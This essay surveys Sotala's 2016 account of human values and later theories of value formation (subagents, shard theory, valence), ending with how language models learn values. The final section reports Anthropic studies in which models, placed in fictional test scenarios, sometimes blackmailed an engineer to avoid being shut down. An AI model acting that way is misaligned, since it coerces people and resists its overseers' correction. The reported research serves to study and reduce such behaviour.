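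Sotala's proposal goes further than these rules in one respect. Carroll and colleagues point out that people in their model cannot directly evaluate a change in their own values, and they suggest adding this ability. Sotala makes such evaluations central, so a person who wanted to become more patient could ask the AI for help. But his proposal includes no way to keep the AI's earlier influence from shaping the person's consent.

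### Eight criteria and Sezener's proposal

Sotala assesses his account by eight criteria, in sections he added after an anonymous reviewer noticed that the paper had no evaluation. He had drafted an earlier list in the *Desiderata* post, where he said he already had an account in mind that might satisfy it. The earlier list included a requirement that the paper's list omits: the definition had to be specific enough for researchers to build simulated agents with similar values.

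He applies the same criteria to Eren Sezener's proposal, which equates a person's values with their reward function. Sezener's learner observes a person's actions and searches all possible computer programs for the one that generates the person's rewards. It uses Solomonoff's universal prior, which favours short programs by halving a program's initial probability for each additional bit of length. No computer can carry out this search exactly, though an approximation might be possible.

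| Criterion | Sotala on his own account | Sotala on Sezener's |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologically realistic | Based on research, but with gaps | Depends on the programs found |
| Compatible with individual variation | Yes | Yes, over a vast range |
| Testable | No novel predictions yet | Too general for novel predictions |
| Integrated with existing theories | Moderately | Possible, but not done |
| Able to model all kinds of values | Any concept can be a value | In principle, but simplicity may not lead to the right ones |
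| Able to model inner conflict and higher-order desires | Partly | Apparently not |
| Able to model changing values | Yes | In principle, if the learner finds the right function |
| Able to extend values to new cases | Yes, by simulation | No obvious way |

The most serious failure is on testability. If an account predicts nothing new, researchers cannot find out whether it is wrong, and an AI built on it might misread people without anyone noticing. Sotala promised follow-up work on this.

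Sotala can describe an addict's wish to quit as negative affect around the concept of being a drug user. He admits that this doesn't fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway, and suggests adding separate mental modules for short-term and long-term reward.

He also concedes that his account would not have predicted a finding associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, that less emotional people tend to make more "utilitarian" judgments, such as sacrificing one person to save several. Greene's dual-process theory attributes these judgments to controlled reasoning and the opposite ones to emotion. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, describes one of the experiments behind it, in which participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for a 5. The extra task slowed their utilitarian judgments, as the theory predicts. If some moral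 judgments do depend on effortful reasoning, a map of affect would not be enough to predict them.

### Would a life with more reward be a better one?

Sotala's claim that his account extends to new cases relies on simulating reward, but a highly rewarding life may not be a good one. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin proposes that a set of values is a suitable target for AI only if a life that scored highly by those values would be good for the person living it. As a rough test, he uses philosophers' lists of what makes a life good, which include pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

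Human reward functions do fairly well by this test at first. A highly rewarding life would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would also include friends and family, if social rewards require real relationships. Some psychologists also think progress in learning is itself rewarding, so such a life would probably include knowledge and new abilities.

Butlin worries mainly that the reward signal arises inside the organism. Food causes the signal, but direct brain stimulation might too. Someone who spent their life wired to a stimulator would then have a highly rewarding life, but many philosophers would deny that it was a good one. Butlin also doubts that people have a single reward function, or perhaps any at all.

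He classes Sotala's values with learned estimates of value rather than with reward functions, so the objection does not apply to the map of concepts. It does apply to the simulation, because a simulated person on a stimulator would receive a great deal of reward and might come to value the arrangement highly. Sotala could reply that most people dislike the idea now, so the AI's check against present values would rule it out. But that protection depends on people's present feelings rather than on the simulation. Someone who already liked the idea would not have it, which is a problem unless one thinks the stimulator really is good for that person.

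### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a problem for any AI that learns values from behaviour, Sezener's included. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's errors and biases:

behaviour = p(R)

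In the experiment with treats, a child who points at the tray with five receives two. Three explanations fit her behavior. She may want more treats but be unable to stop herself from pointing at the five, she may want to do exactly what she does and plan perfectly, or she may want nothing at all and have a planner that makes her point anyway. More observations would not show which explanation is right, because the proof holds even if the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

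Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Given a full description of the child's behaviour, a programmer needs only a few more lines to add "she is rewarded for whatever she does" or "she has no rewards and does this anyway", so these explanations are about as short as any can be. Reversing both parts of the sensible explanation gives a child who hates treats and reliably acts against her own wishes. This version is about as simple as the sensible one, yet an AI that accepted it would keep treats away from her.

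These results hold for any programming language that can express such steps briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible account of human planning would have to include many details, such as one study's finding that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, an effect that seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

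Sotala's learner uses affect as well as behaviour, so a theorem about behaviour alone does not refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves suggest that looking inside an agent may help. In their example, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and call because she trusts her cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and call because his confident manner suggests a strong hand. She calls in both cases, but an observer could tell which she wants from her reasoning if they knew what the symbols in it stood for. For a human, the observer would have to know what different brain states stand for.

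Psychology can identify a brain process as pleasure or craving and find out what causes it and which behaviour it predicts. But someone still has to decide that one of these processes indicates what a person values and that another is a source of error. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and say nobody can derive it from observation alone. Sotala makes such an assumption when he gives more weight to liking than to wanting.

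An AI could use other psychological signals instead of affect. Turchin and Denkenberger report in *Literature Review* that Armstrong has proposed treating regret as information about a person's true reward. They object that this would reveal nothing about someone with a disorder that made them regret every choice. Affect has a similar weakness, since a severely depressed parent may feel no pleasure when she thinks of her children and still value them.

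Sotala thus chooses the missing assumption rather than deriving it, but the choice can still be reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and when they are acting irrationally, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. An account based on affect fits many of these shared judgments, such as that the child wants more treats, but the case of the depressed parent suggests that it does not fit all of them.

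## Later accounts of how values form, and what AI systems learn from now

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sotala argued that AI safety needed more people with a background in psychology or cognitive science, and named the definition of human values as one of four problems they could work on. He called his own 2016 paper on the problem very preliminary and thought that a proper answer would take a full research programme. His later work dealt with the mind more generally. *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019), a series of forum posts that draws on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation, describes a person as a collection of subagents, parts of the mind with their own goals and beliefs.

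### Subagents and inner conflict

The 2016 account could not fully explain why an addict who wants to quit keeps taking the drug. The series explains this as a disagreement between subagents. According to the opening post, *Sequence introduction*, people change their behaviour when the mind as a whole thinks the new behaviour is probably better, no influential subagent is convinced that it is bad, and the person has enough slack in their life to consider it. A smoker may believe that quitting is better and still fail because one subagent expects evenings without cigarettes to be unbearable.

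Sotala thinks some subagents gain influence in certain states, such as fear. Suppose one subagent rates a cigarette at +6 and another at −4, and the smoker smokes when the weighted sum of the ratings is positive. When she is calm, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the sum is 1.8 − 2.8 = −1 and she doesn't smoke. Under stress the weights swap, so the sum is 4.2 − 1.2 = +3 and she does. An AI that gave both subagents equal weight would get +1, so it would wrongly predict that she smokes when calm and underestimate the sum when she is stressed.

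More observation might not help. Ratings of +11 and −9, with weights that vary only between 0.4 and 0.6, also produce −1 when she is calm and +3 under stress. Someone mildly torn with large mood swings would therefore make the same choices as someone badly torn with small ones.

Subagents explain inner conflict, but they also mean the AI has no single map of values to learn. In a comment on the series, Sotala wrote that different subagents have different models of the world and different priorities. He still thought that values mostly concern experiences the person has previously classified as good or bad, which preserves the link to past reward. But he now described ethics as a negotiation. Within one person, ethical principles are rules that all the subagents can broadly accept, and they prevent a subagent that is briefly in control from doing something the others will reverse as soon as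 the balance of power shifts. For instance, the smoker might decide on a calm day never to keep cigarettes at home. A rule against murder works in a similar way between people.

Sotala also doubted that ranking whole worlds as better or worse was particularly useful, and compared it to asking whether a hammer is better than a saw. This is a substantial change, because his earlier value learner had to rank outcomes. When a reader asked what the series implied for AI alignment, he said he was still working that out. The reader hoped that several simple utility functions competing in predictable ways would be easier to model than one convoluted function. That would require a way to identify the subagents, and Sotala did not know how to test whether they are separate parts or one process acting on contradictory beliefs. In a short definition of "subagent", he allows that subagents may be passive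 sets of beliefs that the same system consults one at a time.

In the forum discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* (2022), one contributor says he based his own account of values, the "life-goals framework," on ideas from Sotala's series. He sees subagents as strategies for meeting a person's needs. A life goal begins as such a strategy, but the person comes to identify with it and pursues it independently of the original need. This could explain why a child keeps sharing after the praise stops, because she has come to see herself as generous. The contributor adds that early reinforcement may determine whether such an identity forms.

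Rigoli (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, gives a different reason why values last. In his framework, learning from reward changes people's values when their society changes, while imitating others preserves the old ones. So the child may keep sharing because everyone around her does.

### Inherited emotions, shards and valence

Three other accounts also explain values through emotion or reward. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) starts from emotions that humans share with other mammals. Shard theory (Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, 2022) treats values as influences on decisions, shaped by past reward. Steven Byrnes's *Valence series* (2023) describes a brain signal that makes thoughts appealing or unappealing. These accounts resemble Sotala's in places, but that doesn't show that he influenced them. Sarma and Hay do not cite him, and one critic of shard theory said that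 most of its true claims had already appeared in research on predictive processing and multi-agent minds.

| Account | What a value is | How reward produces it | What an AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala's 2016 paper | A concept with a good or bad feeling attached | Rewards in similar past situations shape the concept and the feeling | Learn a person's concepts and feelings |
| Mammalian value systems | A product of inherited emotions, human thought and culture | Inherited emotions guide behaviour, and thought and culture build on them | Start from the inherited emotions and learn the rest by observation |
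| Shard theory | An influence on decisions that certain situations trigger | Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it | Form values by a similar process |
| Valence | What people say when someone asks for their values | Innate drives make some thoughts appealing, including the thought of professing a value | Mostly outside the scope of the series |

**Mammalian values.** Sarma and Hay take a list of seven emotional systems from the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI would use these as its initial assumptions about what people value. Sotala's learner lacked a definition of the sources of reward. The list supplies part of that definition, but it covers emotions and omits hunger and pain.

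Better initial assumptions should let the AI learn from fewer examples and so make fewer harmful mistakes. One of Sarma and Hay's examples is a household robot that has learned that a pet is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Suppose the family could be keeping the animal for companionship or for food, and each affectionate act is four times as likely if the reason is companionship. After one such act, a robot that started with even odds would put the odds of companionship at 4 to 1, while one that started at 19 to 1, because mammals care for others, would put them at 76 to 1. But on a farm that raises animals for food, a robot starting at 19 to 1 would need three equally strong pieces of contrary evidence before it favoured the correct explanation.

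Sarma and Hay also hope that an AI could find common ground beneath cultural conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice, and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. This works when people want different things for compatible reasons. But people who share a value can still conflict, as when two parents who both care for their children compete for the last place at a school.

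*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard" that influences decisions in similar situations. Several shards can be active at once. In Pope and Turner's terms, a juice shard "bids" for plans that involve drinking juice.

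A shard makes some decisions more likely, much like the direct learning that Hayden and Niv propose. Unlike a value function, it need not contain any estimate of future reward. This helps explain why a person might reject the brain stimulator, a conclusion that Sotala's learner needed a separate check to reach. Someone with a friendship shard favours plans that include friends, and may have no shard that favours a life attached to a machine, however rewarding that life would be.

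Values formed early may also affect which values a person accepts later. A contributor to the 2022 discussion imagines someone who has learned not to steal and then encounters utilitarianism, which might permit robbing a bank to make many people happier. The person can reject utilitarianism, use it only for questions such as where to donate, or adopt a version with a rule against theft. This resembles the negotiation between Sotala's subagents.

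Pope and Turner think genes supply only crude rewards. Genes could hardly encode a fear of death directly, because the concept of death forms during life and in no predictable place in the brain. One critic objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. A defender of the theory replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, yet probably isn't hardcoded. Genes may instead affect how well the relevant brain regions learn. If so, heritability alone cannot show how much of a value is innate.

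On the podcast AXRP, Pope said that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He compared this to copying a painting. A camera reproduces every colour more exactly, but a human painter also reproduces things nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushwork. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the camera gives finer control over what one can measure.

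The analogy has another weakness. A contributor to the 2022 discussion thought that people with identical reward circuits would still develop very different values, because their experiences differ. An AI trained by a humanlike process might therefore develop humanlike values that few people would want it to have. Another critic suspected that people learn to cooperate because others can respond to what they do, and doubted that a much more powerful being would learn to cooperate this way. A defender answered that engineers control an AI's rewards and can reinforce cooperation.

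Byrnes defines valence as a number that the brain assigns to each thought. If "I could open the window" has positive valence, the thought persists and the person may get up. If it has negative valence, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. Valence combines features of reward and of a value function. Pain makes it negative at once, but the idea of walking to a shop for sweets can have positive valence because the person expects to enjoy the sweets later. Sotala focused on liking, but valence is closer to wanting. Someone may feel motivated to fetch a sweater from upstairs without enjoying the climb.

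Valence belongs to thoughts, so an activity can have more than one valence. "Going to the gym" may appeal to a person when she thinks of her New Year's resolution and put her off when she thinks of the cold and noise. *Valence & Normativity*, the second post in the series, explains smoking in the same way. The smoker likes the thought of the sensations and dislikes the thought of herself as someone who craves them, so her decision depends on where her attention goes. The calculation is the same as for the two subagents, with attention in place of influence. Byrnes can therefore explain the conflict with a single valuation system, and the smoker's choices alone would not show whether he or Sotala is right.

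Byrnes's account also casts doubt on a map that gives each concept an affect value. He regards a concept's valence as a learned rule of thumb for judging plans that involve it. For example, "capitalism" has a positive valence for him and a negative one for a friend, but they also disagree about what counts as capitalism. These differences mostly cancel out, so the two tend to agree on specific economic policies. An AI given only their feelings about the word would wrongly predict that they disagree about policy.

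Byrnes does not equate valence with values either. He prefers to define people's values as what they say they value when asked, and notes that someone who values being a good friend may be a bad one. In a discussion of another proposal to identify human values with valence, a commenter accepted that the brain might use a common currency for decisions and predictions, but denied that this was what people mean by values, which he thought belonged to a higher level of description. Like a price, such a currency would show how much someone wants something but not why. An AI that learned only valence would treat the smoker's craving as something to satisfy, while one that only asked people about their values would learn how they like to see themselves.

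### Can an AI find human concepts without knowing human values?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that different minds may converge on the same "natural abstractions", so that an AI and a human could share the concept of a tree even if they learned it differently. Sotala told him in an exchange of comments that he had pursued a very similar idea and had got farthest with it in the 2016 paper.

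Sotala had also suggested testing whether an AI and people organize their concepts alike by comparing the AI's internal representations with human brain activity. The comparison would resemble one by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), who recorded people's brain activity while they looked at the names and drawings of tools and dwellings. A program trained on most participants' responses to the words could reliably classify the remaining participant's responses to the drawings in 8 of 12 cases.

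But Sotala had come to think that concepts depend heavily on people's tasks. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by imagining how a third "reference" island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had great difficulty understanding maps drawn from above. Sotala concluded that people find a concept natural when it helps them get what they innately value in their environment, so predicting human concepts would require studying those innate values through psychology and neuroscience.

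Wentworth agreed that values affect which concepts a mind uses. Aliens with no interest in the Earth's surface, for example, would probably have no concept of a tree. But he expected the available concepts to form a discrete set that does not depend on anyone's values, rather than a continuum with many slight variants of "tree". If so, an AI could identify human concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values. He also interpreted Sotala's example of aircraft and land ownership differently. He thought the concept of ownership had stayed the same, but lawyers had defined it badly and had to correct the definition when a new case arose.

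Another commenter doubted that concepts are discrete, giving the example of compressing a picture of a dog into 100 colours. The best palette changes slightly with the dog, the angle and the measure of error. Wentworth replied with a picture of points that form six clusters. Different methods may draw the boundaries slightly differently, or merge the clusters into three or two, but they do not produce a continuous range of groupings.

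The example of the navigators is compatible with either view, since both ways of navigating could belong to Wentworth's discrete set. In his own example, an AI would still need psychology to learn whether a person sees six clusters or two. Even a perfect concept of land ownership would not be enough for the AI to predict how much control over the air a landowner would give up for the benefits of flight.

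### What language models learn from

Developers currently train language models on human ratings and written principles rather than on maps of affect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a preference model learns to give each answer a score s. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model with the score as its reward. The ratings record which answer people chose but not why, so Sotala's objection to preferences still applies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, continues this criticism, arguing that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and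 that the people affected should agree on these standards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also trains them on a written constitution that describes how Claude should act and why. The constitution is closer to a standard for a role, although Anthropic writes it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well such training carries over to new situations. Their tests placed an AI in fictional scenarios where it could pursue its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had previously trained its models mostly on ordinary chats, which had not prepared them for situations in which they could act on their own.

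The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in scenarios much like the tests, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples by the preference model's scores worked even less well. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a user facing a dilemma, did at least as well. Claude had revised each piece of advice to fit the constitution, and without that revision the rate was 19 per cent.

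Training directly on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, but training on the advice conversations did. This parallels Sotala's point about land ownership, that knowing why people want something helps more in a new case than a list of their past choices. But the reasons in these experiments came from a company's document, and nobody had to discover what a particular person values. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it.

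Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers suggest that it then fell back on what its original training text had taught it about AI characters, much of which came from science fiction. This resembles the shard theorists' claim that values become active only in certain contexts, though a single comparison of names is weak evidence for the wider theory.

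*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less optimistic about trained values. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to tell why they act as they do. His team at Anthropic therefore examines the models' internal activity, just as Sotala wanted to examine what underlies people's choices.

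Some writers still want a definition of human values first. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a recent forum post, assumes that engineers will one day have nearly aligned AI that can learn the rest itself, but only if they can tell it what "human values" means. It proposes taking the definition from the evolution of human behaviour and moral intuitions. These intuitions rank some outcomes and leave others open. If they rank A above B but don't place C, three strict rankings fit them: C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. The AI would still need some way to choose among these.

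The post also expresses the hope that evolutionary theory will show when people are mistaken about what they value, for instance in surroundings unlike those in which humans evolved. That would supply the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say observation cannot provide. But evolutionary success means reproducing, and by that standard a couple who use contraception because they don't want children are making a mistake, though most people would say the couple know what they want.
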